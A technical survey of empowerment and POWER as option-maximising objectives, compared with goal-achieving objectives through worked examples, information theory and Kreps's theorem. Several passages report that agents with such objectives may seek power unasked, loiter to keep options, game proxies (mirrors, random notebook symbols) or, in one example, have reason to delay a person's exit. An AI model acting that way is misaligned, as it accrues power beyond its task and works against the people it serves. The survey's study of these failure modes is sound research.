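# Maximising options and achieving goals as objectives for AI agents

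## Two kinds of objective and three senses of equivalence

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, and its objective is the quantity that its designers set it to maximise. Most objectives name an end, such as winning a game or bringing a parcel to the right address. Since about 2005 a smaller line of research has worked with objectives that name no end, and that reward an agent for the range of ends it could still bring about. A goal-achieving objective scores the outcomes that the agent actually reaches. An option-maximising objective scores how many outcomes, or how wide a range of them, it can still reach. An option, in this sense, is an outcome that an agent or person could bring about from where they stand, whether or not they ever do. (Reinforcement learning also has a narrower technical use of the word. As Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A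 survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, explain, researchers there often call a learned routine such as "go to the door" an option. That is a different thing.)

Whether the two objectives are equivalent matters for both design and safety. Designers often do not know what goal they want an agent to serve. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) points out that people may pursue their own goals poorly, may not know them, or may change them. An objective that only keeps options open would spare the designer from guessing. The safety concern is that, if options help with nearly every goal, an agent with an ordinary goal may gather options, and with them power, although nobody asked it to.

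### States, actions and return

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Its standard model is the Markov decision process. This has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and usually a reward. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

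The agent's score for a whole run is its return, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) sets out the whole model in these terms.

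The designer can express a goal in the model by giving a reward of 1 in the goal state and 0 everywhere else. A goal can also cover several states. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) treats a goal as the set of all states in which it counts as attained, so the goal of being dry would include every state with a roof in it.

Options are harder to express as a return, because they are a property of the agent's position, whereas a return is a property of a course of action. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) points out that empowerment, a measure of options in bits, depends on the state, the available actions and how the world responds, but not on the agent's policy. To turn such a measure into an objective, a designer has to reward the agent at each step for the options it has then. The policy then affects the total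 reward, because it determines which positions the agent visits.

### A hall with four exits

Suppose an agent starts in front of two doors. It must choose one, and it cannot go back through any door it takes. The left door leads to a hall, where the agent can wait as long as it likes or leave by one of four exits, which lead to permanent outcomes A, B, C and D respectively. The right door leads to a fifth permanent outcome, G. Only these five outcomes count as options or possible goals, so being in the hall cannot itself be a goal.

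An agent whose goal is A goes left and takes the exit to A, while an agent whose goal is G goes right. An agent that earns one point per step for each outcome it can still reach also goes left, because the hall offers four outcomes and G only one. It then stays in the hall forever, because taking any exit would cut its reward from four points a step to one. This behaviour is not limited to toy examples. Belikov warns that an agent with an empowerment reward may settle in a small region where it can switch among many states.

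Judging how good the left door is for an agent whose goal is unknown requires a goal prior, which is a probability for each goal that the agent or person might have. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use a probability distribution over reward functions. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the prior can represent an observer's uncertainty about one person's objective, a set of skills that the person may try out, or a population of people who want different things.

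If each of the five outcomes has a probability of one fifth, the left door keeps the goal within reach in four cases out of five, and the right door in one. This assumes that the agent knows the goal by the time it stands in the hall. An agent that never finds out can only guess among the exits, and its chance of success is one in five by either door. On this count, open exits are useful only to an agent that will know which one to use. Turner and colleagues make the same assumption in POWER, their measure of what a state allows. They take the best return for each reward function separately and then average. Averaging first and then picking the single best policy would usually give a lower number.

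The count also depends on the prior. If G has probability $p$, the left door serves the goal with probability $1-p$, however the remaining probability is divided among A, B, C and D. The right door is therefore better when $p$ exceeds one half. Turner and colleagues show that even a dead end can have the highest POWER of any state, if the prior puts all its weight on that dead end.

Discounting shifts the threshold a little, because G is one step nearer than the other outcomes. With a reward of 1 for every step in the goal state and $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is 9 for an agent that wants G and 8.1 for one that wants A. The right door then wins once $p$ exceeds $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$, about 0.47. A very impatient agent, with $\gamma$ below one quarter, should go right even when all five goals are equally likely. It is simpler to set time aside and score a goal 1 if it is within reach and 0 if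 it is not, which gives these figures:

| Situation | Outcomes still in reach | Chance that the goal is in reach, all five equally likely | The same chance, with G at 0.6 and the others at 0.1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Hall | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| G | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| A, B, C or D (each) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

### Who holds the options

In the hall as described, the options are the agent's own. Much of the early research also concerned an agent's own options. In *Keep Your Options Open*, for example, empowerment measured an agent's own control and guided the simulated evolution of its sensors.

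More recent designs often aim to increase a person's options instead of the agent's. The assistant in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* learns to increase the influence of the human's actions on what happens later. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. Its assistant fills in predictable text, such as boilerplate code, and leaves the design decisions to the human. Heitzig and Potham go further and have the AI maximise a combined measure of the power of everyone it affects, without any belief about what those people want. They object that earlier methods for limiting an AI's side effects measure what the agent's actions rule out from the agent's perspective rather than a human's.

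Whose options the score counts makes a large difference. Suppose a person is in the hall and a robot has the keys to the exits. The robot has a reason to unlock them if its score counts the exits open to her, but nothing in the score stops it from locking her in if only the exits open to the robot count. The supposition about knowledge is also easier to grant in her case, since she may well know what she wants when the robot does not. And she can leave whenever she likes, so the robot's objective does not by itself make anyone wait forever. But a robot that earns a point at every step for each exit open to her loses points when she leaves, so it still has some reason to delay her.

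### Same ranking, same conduct, bound

"Equivalent" can mean at least three things, and much apparent disagreement seems to come from confusing them. Two objectives have the same ranking if they order situations the same way. They have the same conduct if they lead to the same actions. They are related by a bound if a high score on one guarantees some minimum score on the other.

With five equally likely goals, counting outcomes and averaging over goals give the same ranking, because the chance that the goal is in reach is the number of reachable outcomes divided by five. If G instead has a prior probability of 0.6, the two rankings differ, because the hall still has more options than G but a lower chance of containing the goal.

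Two measures can rank situations identically without leading agents to act identically. Under the equal prior, the two measures agree about every situation, but the option-counting agent waits in the hall while an agent that wants A walks through it. They act differently because the ranking is based on an average over goals, while an agent with a goal acts on that goal alone. The two agents do act alike at the first door, so any claim that agents act alike needs to include which choice it covers.

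A stricter kind of ranking does determine optimal behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares reward functions by how they order policies, or whole courses of conduct, instead of situations. If two reward functions order all policies alike, they have the same optimal policies, because the same policies rank highest. But two reward functions can share their optimal policies and still order the rest differently. In the hall, suppose one objective gives a reward of 1 for A and 0 for everything else, and a second is the same except that it gives one half for G. If time is ignored, the best policy under both is to go left and exit to A, but the first ranks G and B equally, while the second ranks G above B.

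This disagreement never affects how a perfect agent behaves, but it can affect a fallible one. Skalse and Abate also study agents that favour better actions without always taking the best one, and they prove that two reward functions produce the same policy in such an agent only if they order all policies the same way. Real learned agents are fallible, so agreement on the best policy is weaker evidence of identical behaviour than it seems.

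A bound is a weaker requirement than either, and it can hold even when the ranking fails. If the goal is G with probability 0.6, every outcome still has a probability of at least 0.1 of being the goal, so an agent with $k$ outcomes in reach has a chance of at least $k/10$ that the goal is among them. The hall, with four outcomes, guarantees 0.4, even though G with its single outcome does better. This guarantee is an average over possible goals, so the hall's four exits guarantee nothing to a person who wants G. It also covers only what the agent can reach, and an agent that waits in the hall forever has four outcomes in reach but attains none of them. The converse fails too, because arriving at A is complete success for someone who wants A but leaves only one outcome in reach.

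Skalse and colleagues prove more general bounds between pairs of reward functions. They define a distance between reward functions such that a small distance limits the regret, which is the return an agent loses under one reward function when it optimises the other. A large distance guarantees that some such loss is possible. At distance zero the two functions order all policies alike, so this sort of bound is a graded form of the strict ranking. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives a bound that connects options to goals directly. Under certain assumptions, and for a long enough horizon, a person's effective empowerment (the information that their actual actions carry about future states) gives a lower bound on the square of their average reward. One of those assumptions is that the goal prior is uniform over the possible rewards, much like the equal fifths above.

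### Three views

Suppose a person in the hall wants to reach A, and somebody bricks up the exits to B, C and D before she leaves. She still walks to A just as she would have otherwise. Has she lost anything?

One view holds that having options is the same as achieving goals, averaged over the goals one might have. Turner and colleagues come close to this view when they define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. On this view, her loss depends on the prior probability of each goal. She lost three quarters of her prospects if A, B, C and D were equally likely, and nothing if A was certain. A second view holds that only achieved ends have value and that options are worth having only as means to them. She got what she wanted, so on this view she has lost nothing. The third view holds that options count whether or not anyone uses them, so she is worse off with one exit than with four.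 Its best-known source is the economist Amartya Sen, whose work Heitzig and Potham draw on. Sen looks at a person's capability (what she is really able to do or be) as well as her functionings (what she actually does or is).

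## Empowerment as a measure of options

Counting an agent's options is easy in a hall where every door opens and leads where it should. It is harder when doors stick or lead to the wrong place, or when the agent can reach too many outcomes to list. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed a measure called empowerment that extends the count to these cases. It treats the agent's actions as a message sent into the world and measures how much of that message the agent could read back from the result.

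### Information and channel capacity

The measure comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon developed for communication lines. Its basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about something before one observes it:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

If $Y$ has four equally likely values, its entropy is 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to pin it down. If its value is certain, the entropy is 0. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains about $Y$ once $X$ is known, and the mutual information of the two is the difference:

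$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Let $X$ be an agent's action and $Y$ the state that follows. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, points out that the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ combines the variety of outcomes with control over them. It is 0 bits for a lift that goes to a random floor whatever button one presses, because the button has no effect, and also for a lift stuck on the third floor, which is perfectly predictable but has only one outcome.

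Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. An agent that always leaves the hall by the exit to A scores 0, because its outcome never varies, although it could have gone elsewhere. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the highest mutual information that any distribution of actions could produce:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

Mutual information also does not distinguish influence from correlation. Belikov describes a robot that watches a dealer stack cards, and waves left for a red card and right for a black one. Anyone can later read the robot's movements off the stack, so each card adds one bit of mutual information (if both colours are equally common), although the robot never touched the cards. A capacity calculation avoids this problem if it sets the actions independently of the cards, because the stack then carries no information about the waving.

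### The definition and the deterministic case

Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment as the capacity of the channel from a sequence of $n$ actions to what the agent's sensor shows afterwards:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_{t+n} \mid S_t = s)$$

An agent that has a hundred different actions but can't tell their results apart has an empowerment of 0. If it can reliably bring about either of two states that it can tell apart, it has an empowerment of 1 bit.

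*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) proves that in a deterministic world, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of reachable states. Each action sequence has exactly one result, so $H(S \mid A)$ is 0 and only the entropy of the result is left to maximise. That entropy is highest when all reachable states are equally likely.

An agent in the hall can wait or take one of four exits, so it can reach five states in one step, and its empowerment is $\log_2 5$, about 2.32 bits. In outcome G it can only stay where it is, so its empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. The total for the hall is five here, not four as earlier, because empowerment in its plain form counts every state the agent can distinguish, including the hall itself.

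| Position | States in reach after one step | Empowerment, one step | States in reach after two steps | Empowerment, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 bit | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Hall | 5 | 2.32 bits | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| G, or any of A to D | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

The ranking therefore depends on the horizon. The hall ranks above the start with a one-step horizon but below it with a two-step horizon, because the agent can still reach G only from the start.

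The logarithm never changes the ranking of positions an agent is sure to reach, but it can change what the agent does under risk. Suppose an agent can either enter the hall, which has 5 reachable states, or toss a coin that sends it to a room with 16 reachable states or a dead end with 1. The gamble is better by the plain count, with an average of 8.5 states against 5, but worse in bits, with an average of 2 against 2.32.

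Klyubin and colleagues computed empowerment on grids where an agent can step in four directions or stand still. On an open grid it can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, so its five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. A fixed box slightly lowers empowerment nearby because it blocks some routes. A box that the agent can push raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent controls the box's position as well as its own. But the pushable box makes no difference if the agent's sensor does not show it.

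### Noise and feedback

Noise lowers empowerment even when every state stays within reach. Suppose the hall has a slippery floor, and each of the five actions has its intended result with probability 0.8 and each of the other four results with probability 0.05. The agent can still reach all five states, but its choice of action leaves about 1.12 bits of uncertainty about the result. Its empowerment therefore falls from 2.32 bits to 1.2, roughly what 2.3 reliable choices would give. If all five results were equally likely whatever the agent did, its empowerment would be 0.

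Agents that seek empowerment will therefore avoid noisy places. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) point out in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that a place the agent has not explored also looks noisy to it, because its model of the world cannot predict what happens there. The agent may then avoid a place that would have given it more control.

Feedback can increase an agent's empowerment. The 2005 definition is open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes its whole action sequence in advance. If the hall's four exits were shuffled, and signs showed the new order only once the agent was inside, an agent with a fixed sequence would reach A, B, C or D by chance. It would have 0 bits of control over which exit it reached, whereas an agent that could read the signs and choose its moves accordingly would have 2 bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic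 Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a closed-loop measure for this reason. Its value is never lower than the open-loop one, because a fixed sequence is a policy that ignores observations.

### Measuring empowerment and acting on it

The distribution of actions that attains the capacity is used only to measure a state. In the hall, it gives each of the five actions a probability of one fifth, so an agent that followed it would leave on its first move four times out of five. But an agent rewarded for its own empowerment waits in the hall, as the option-counting agent did.

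Salge and colleagues stress that an empowerment-driven agent works out how it could affect the world and goes where it could do so most, but that the calculation does not commit it to using that influence. The waiting agent is an extreme case. Its potential empowerment is 2.32 bits at every step, but its effective empowerment is 0 because the actions it takes never vary. An objective that rewards only effective empowerment would make the agent move, but would not favour any particular exit.

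### Estimating empowerment from experience

The standard exact method for calculating empowerment in noisy worlds, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, starts with a guess at the best distribution of actions and repeatedly improves it. It has to go through every action sequence and every state. Five possible actions over five steps make 3,125 sequences, and a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has $2^{400}$ possible states. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) replaces the exact calculation with a lower bound that neural networks can learn from images.

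1. It turns the information round. Since mutual information is symmetric, it also equals $H(A \mid s) - H(A \mid s', s)$, the uncertainty about the actions beforehand minus the uncertainty left once one has seen the end state $s'$. This form does not require a model of how the world works.

2. It trains a network, the decoder $q$, to guess which actions led from $s$ to $s'$, using the agent's past experience. The decoder's guesses cannot on average beat the true probabilities, so they give a lower bound:

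$$I(A;S' \mid s) \;\ge\; H(A \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(A \mid s', s)\right]$$

3. It then adjusts the distribution of action sequences, giving more weight to sequences that the decoder can recognise from their results. A limit on the entropy of the actions keeps this step from running off to infinity. The method alternates between training the decoder and adjusting the distribution.

4. The weights need a normalising constant to make them sum to 1, and the logarithm of that constant is the empowerment estimate (up to a scale factor). Another network learns to output the estimate directly, so the agent can score a new state cheaply.

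A two-step example in the hall shows why the constant gives the empowerment. If actions after leaving have no effect, there are 25 action sequences. Six lead to each of A, B, C and D, and only "wait, wait" leaves the agent in the hall. Given that the agent ended in A, an ideal decoder assigns probability $\tfrac{1}{6}$ to each of the six sequences that lead there, whereas it can identify "wait, wait" with certainty. The weights sum to $24 \times \tfrac{1}{6} + 1 = 5$, so the hall's empowerment is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. An agent that tried all 25 sequences equally often would achieve only 2.16 bits, because it would rarely stay in the hall.

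Mohamed and Rezende compared their estimates with exact values in small rooms with at most 400 states and found the peaks in the same places. No such check is possible in large worlds, where a lower bound can mislead. If the decoder is worse in one region than in another, the first region looks less empowered than it is, and the agent heads for the wrong place.

Later methods differ in what the decoder recognises. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, by Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), it recognises skills instead of fixed action sequences. Skills are learned policies that react to what happens along the way. One policy learns skills whose results the decoder can tell apart, which gives a lower bound on the empowerment of the state where they begin. A second policy gets this bound as its reward and moves to states from which many skills are possible. When Ji and colleagues tried Mohamed and Rezende's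 method and a 2021 successor on a simulated four-legged "ant", the ant barely moved.

In a continuous world without noise, an agent could send unlimited information through arbitrarily fine differences in its movements. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to the sensor to prevent this, and treats the world as roughly linear over short horizons. A known procedure then calculates the capacity directly by dividing a limited total action strength among the directions in which actions affect the sensor most.

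Estimates of empowerment are still unreliable. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) compares its own estimator, which learns from recorded behaviour, with four others on simulated ant tasks. One gave almost every state its maximum score, which leaves an agent with no guide to where to move. Another captured only coarse trends, a third failed, and the fourth gave values with practically no upper limit. However, adding a bonus from the new estimator to a goal-reaching learner sped up learning on several tasks.

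### What the agents do without a reward

In a maze, empowerment is high in central places. Klyubin and colleagues calculated ten-step empowerment for each cell of a 100-cell maze, and found that it was generally higher in cells with a shorter average distance to the others. Their experiment had no moving agent, but one that kept moving to cells with higher empowerment would end up at a good starting point for most destinations. Mohamed and Rezende estimated that empowerment was highest in the middle of a large room, at the centre of a cross-shaped room and near the doors between two rooms. When they added a locked door, empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then at the door.

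Salge and colleagues list pole balancing among the problems that empowerment has solved, with no reward for keeping the pole up. This is probably because a small push can send an upright pole either way, whereas an agent with weak motors can do little with a fallen one.

Empowerment also gives agents a reason to avoid danger. Klyubin and colleagues suggested treating death as a state in which all actions have the same effect, so that empowerment drops to 0. In one of Mohamed and Rezende's simulations, a predator chased the agent, which was sent to a random place if caught. The agent learned to escape. In another, the agent built a wall to keep flowing lava out of its corridor.

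Ji and colleagues ran the largest test among these studies. In Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters, their agent unlocked 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run. Earlier agents that explored without rewards from the game unlocked about 5.5 with the same amount of training. Some agents built shelters out of plants and crafting tables early in training. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting.

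This is good evidence that empowerment can produce varied behaviour without a specified task, but the score was not entirely neutral. Ji and colleagues counted only changes to the agent's inventory, so gathering materials is close to what the score measured. Survival and shelter are more surprising, since the inventory included neither.

The same experiments also show that seeking options does not lead an agent to use them. In a ball game, the ant walks to the ball and stays close to it under the empowerment-seeking policy. It kicks the ball only when the training procedure switches to one of the skills. Ji and colleagues describe the first phase as gathering power and the second as spending it.

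### Mirrors and echoes

The original measure is based on what the agent perceives. A second 2005 paper by Klyubin and colleagues, quoted in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), described empowerment as control that the agent "has and perceives". An agent can therefore get a high score by controlling its own observations while changing very little else.

Suppose G contains a mirror and is the only place where the robot's camera can see its body. If the robot can take 32 poses that it can tell apart, its empowerment is 5 bits in G and 2.32 bits in the hall, so it would now choose the dead end. Hearing echoes of its own calls has the same effect, as does a second agent that answers every message predictably. Belikov shows that two agents can earn the maximum reward by exchanging arbitrary messages, and that an agent with a notebook may learn to fill it with random symbols.

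Measuring the whole state of the world instead of the camera image gives the hall the highest score again. If the robot can strike a pose as it moves, it can reach 160 combinations of place and pose from the hall, which is 7.32 bits, compared with 5 bits in G. But most of the score still comes from posing. The scores return to 2.32 and 0 bits only if the designer restricts the measure to location.

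*Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proposes a more general test: an agent's control over its observations counts only if the agent exerts it by changing the state of the environment. This rules out a robot that writes directly into its own camera feed, but not the notebook, since marks on paper change the environment. Whether it rules out the mirror depends on whether the robot's body is part of the environment.

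In practice, researchers choose which variables to measure empowerment over. When Ji and colleagues included all of the ant's joints and positions as well as the ball, the ant went to the middle of the arena and could score well without touching the ball. It went to the ball when they measured empowerment over the ball's position alone. They left health and hunger out of the Crafter score because fine control over health would include skills for damaging it. Choosing variables requires much less knowledge than writing a full reward function, but it brings back some of the judgement about goals that empowerment was supposed to avoid.

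### A drive for agents that have no goal yet

Klyubin and colleagues wanted a motive that would work before anyone had specified a task. They reasoned from biology that natural selection gives an animal too little feedback to prepare it for every situation separately, so it would benefit from an inner signal that usually points towards survival. This signal should depend only on local knowledge of what actions do, and should work for any body and any surroundings. Their examples were high status in a group of chimpanzees, which widens an animal's choice of mates, and money, which lets people do more things. In board games such as Othello, a player with more available moves is usually better off. They argued that an agent that does not know what to do can follow the rule of thumb of seeking more control.

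Salge and colleagues explain empowerment in terms of preparedness. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and they know this without imagining every situation in which they might need one. Empowerment would similarly let an agent compare positions without evaluating every task it might later face.

The founders limited their claim to cases where everything else is equal, and the hypothesis about animals covers only behaviour in the absence of specific goals. Salge and colleagues add that their evidence does not settle any of the hypotheses behind the measure. They also warn that an agent which maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal state with low empowerment. In the hall, every goal is such a state, since A, B, C, D and G all have 0 bits of empowerment. Preparing helps the agent only if its later goals are among the states it kept within reach,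 and if something eventually makes it stop preparing.

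## The view that having options is achieving goals on average

On the view that having options is achieving goals on average, the value of a position is how well the agent could do from there at each goal it might have, averaged over the goal prior. The calculation of empowerment doesn't include goals.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues give the view an exact form for Markov decision processes:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

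Here $R$ is a reward function, $\mathcal{D}$ is the goal prior over reward functions, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state $s$ under $R$.

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent earns that reward for being in its current state, whatever it does next, so the reward doesn't reflect its control over the future. The remaining rewards have the weights $\gamma$, $\gamma^2$ and so on, which sum to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ therefore turns their total into a weighted average of the rewards at each future step. Without this scaling, the total would usually grow without limit as $\gamma$ approached 1. For example, if the most an agent can get at every future step is a reward of 0.7, its POWER is 0.7 whatever the value of $\gamma$.

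To apply this to the hall, suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The hall has a reward too, so an agent there can settle permanently in the best of five states (the hall, A, B, C or D). The expected highest of $n$ such rewards is $n/(n+1)$, so the hall's POWER is 5/6. An agent in G gets only G's reward, which averages 1/2, so G's POWER is 1/2.

From the start, all six of these states are in reach, but the agent has to spend a step in the hall before it can get to A, B, C or D. The more patient the agent, the less this step matters:

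| Position | POWER, $\gamma = 0.5$ | POWER, $\gamma = 0.9$ | POWER, $\gamma$ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.738 | 0.830 | 0.857 |
| Hall | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| G, or any of A to D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The start has more POWER than the hall once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.91. Similarly, the start has less empowerment than the hall with a one-step horizon and more with a two-step horizon, so the discount factor in POWER acts much like the horizon in empowerment.

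How much an extra option adds depends on the prior. With independent uniform rewards, a second lasting outcome adds 1/6 to an agent's POWER, but a fifth outcome adds only 1/30. If exactly one of five outcomes is the goal and each is equally likely to be it, every outcome adds 1/5. If all states always had the same reward as each other, POWER would be 1/2 everywhere and extra options would add nothing.

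The prior over goals also determines how the agent should treat risk. Consider again the coin toss that sends an agent either to a room with 16 reachable states or to a dead end. With independent uniform rewards, the toss has an expected POWER of about 0.72, against 0.83 for the hall, so the agent should decline it, as it should when maximising bits. If there is only one goal, equally likely to be any of the outcomes, the agent should accept, because only the average number of reachable outcomes matters. On this view, choosing between a count and a logarithm means choosing between assumptions about goals, whereas for empowerment it seemed a technical matter.

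Turner and colleagues think POWER suits Markov decision processes better than empowerment does. The usual $n$-step empowerment measures only where the agent can be after $n$ steps. Turner and colleagues describe two environments in which an agent passes through an intermediate state on its way to a final one. In the first environment, the choice of intermediate state limits the choice of final state, while in the second the agent can choose both independently. Empowerment is equal in the two environments at every horizon, but POWER is higher in the second, the only one where the agent can pick both the best intermediate state and the best final state whatever the rewards are.

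A weakness of POWER is that it assumes the agent follows the best policy for every goal, including policies that no real agent could find. Turner and colleagues point out that any lottery player could buy the winning ticket, yet it would be odd to say that the player can win at will. They propose a variant that averages what the agent would achieve with the policies it knows, so an option counts only to the extent that the agent knows how to take it. In their example, the agent can reach five lasting outcomes, but two of them require particular actions out of an astronomically large number. With uniformly distributed rewards, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, one that has found the three easy outcomes scores 3/4, and one that knows all five scores 5/6.

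### Preference for flexibility

POWER derives a ranking of positions from a prior over goals, whereas an older theorem from economics derives goals from a ranking. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied how people rank menus, which are sets of items from which they will later choose one.

Suppose a woman has to choose the menu for a dinner several months away. If she knows she will want fish, she gains nothing from adding steak to a menu that has fish. But she may rank a menu with both dishes above a menu with either dish alone. No single ranking of the dishes can explain this preference, but it makes sense if she doesn't yet know what she will want.

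Kreps's axioms concern menus drawn from a finite set of items:

- She can compare any two menus, and her comparisons are consistent: if she ranks one menu above a second and the second above a third, she ranks the first above the third.
- She considers a menu at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it.
- If adding certain items to a menu makes no difference to her, it still makes no difference after the menu has gained other items. If steak adds nothing to fish, it adds nothing to fish and soup.

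Anyone who satisfies these axioms ranks menus as if by the formula

$$V(x) = \sum_{s} \max_{b \in x} U(b,s)$$

where $x$ is a menu, each $s$ is a possible future taste, and $U(b,s)$ is how much someone with taste $s$ likes item $b$. It is as if she expects to learn her taste before dinner and then order the best dish for it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, note that one can equally read the sum as an average over equally likely tastes.

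This formula has the same form as POWER, since both find the best choice for each goal separately and then combine the results. A position in a Markov decision process is in effect a menu, or set of options, whose options are courses of action. POWER's ranking of these menus satisfies all of Kreps's axioms. The theorem is close to the converse, because it shows that any ranking of menus that satisfies the axioms is a ranking by goal achievement for some collection of goals.

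A ranking defined without reference to goals can still be written as summed goal achievement if it satisfies the axioms. Dekel and colleagues give the example of someone who simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones. Empowerment in a deterministic world is another example, since it ranks sets of reachable states by their size.

Some ways of valuing options violate the axioms. A person who cares only whether a menu has at least three items breaks the third axiom, because adding an item to a menu of one makes it no better for them, but adding the same item to a menu of two brings it to three and makes it better. Someone who wants dessert left off the menu for fear of ordering it breaks the second. Dekel and colleagues drop the second axiom for most of their analysis to allow for temptation and the benefits of commitment.

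### Which goals?

The theorem guarantees that some collection of tastes fits the ranking, but usually many do. Dekel and colleagues give two for the person who prefers longer menus. With dishes in place of their abstract items, the utilities are:

| Dish | Taste 1 | Taste 2 | Taste 3 | Taste 4 | Taste 5 | Taste 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Steak | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
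| Soup | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Tastes 1 to 3 together give a value of 4 to any menu with one dish, 5 to any menu with two and 6 to the full menu. Tastes 4 to 6 together give these menus 3, 5 and 6. Both collections rank longer menus higher, although they have no taste in common.

An observer can tell the two apart from choices among menus of lotteries. Suppose a menu offers fish, or a coin toss between steak and soup, and someone adds a coin toss between fish and steak. The new item adds nothing to the total for tastes 1 to 3, because each of them ranks something already on the menu at least as high. But it raises the total for tastes 4 to 6 from 4.5 to 5, because taste 5 ranks it above everything else on the menu. Dekel and colleagues prove that choices among menus of this kind determine an essentially unique set of tastes, as long as each taste ranks lotteries by expected utility.

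Sadowski (2013) explains in *Contingent preference for flexibility* that standard representations cannot separate a person's tastes from her beliefs about which taste she will have, because halving the probability of a taste and doubling all its utilities leaves its contribution to the average unchanged. Ahn and Sarver show in *Preference for flexibility and random choice* that one can identify the probabilities of the tastes by also observing what people later choose from their menus, provided that they anticipate those choices correctly.

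Kreps's theorem therefore gives the view only limited support. It shows that a ranking of options can nearly always be written as an average over goals, but not that the person cares about options because of those goals. Someone who likes having more options for their own sake satisfies the axioms just as well. An assistant that observed only a person's choices among menus also could not recover the goal prior, and would have to get it from another source.

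### Goal-reaching as a bound on empowerment

POWER and Kreps's theorem are about how to rank positions. In *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021) linked the objectives that researchers use to train agents. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, an agent receives a goal at the start of each run and a reward for getting close to it. A single policy serves all the goals, so its score is an average over them. Choi and colleagues derive this score from mutual information as follows.

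1. They treat the commanded goal $z$ as a message and the state $s$ that the agent visits as the signal from which an observer tries to read it. The mutual information between the two is

$$I(s;z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\right]$$

2. They replace the true probability $p(z \mid s)$ with the guesses of a decoder $q$. As in Mohamed and Rezende's method, this gives a lower bound:

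$$I(s;z) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\right]$$

3. They let the goals be states and fix the decoder in advance, as a bell curve with spread $\sigma$ centred on the agent's state. The decoder always guesses that the agent's goal was somewhere near where it is:

$$\log q(z \mid s) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert z - s\rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

4. The designer chooses how often to command each goal, so the average of $\log p(z)$ is the same whatever the agent does. The policy can affect only the squared distance between $z$ and $s$.

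An agent that learns to reach commanded goals therefore maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between its commands and the states it reaches. Choi and colleagues say that this bound is generally very loose, because the decoder never adapts to the agent.

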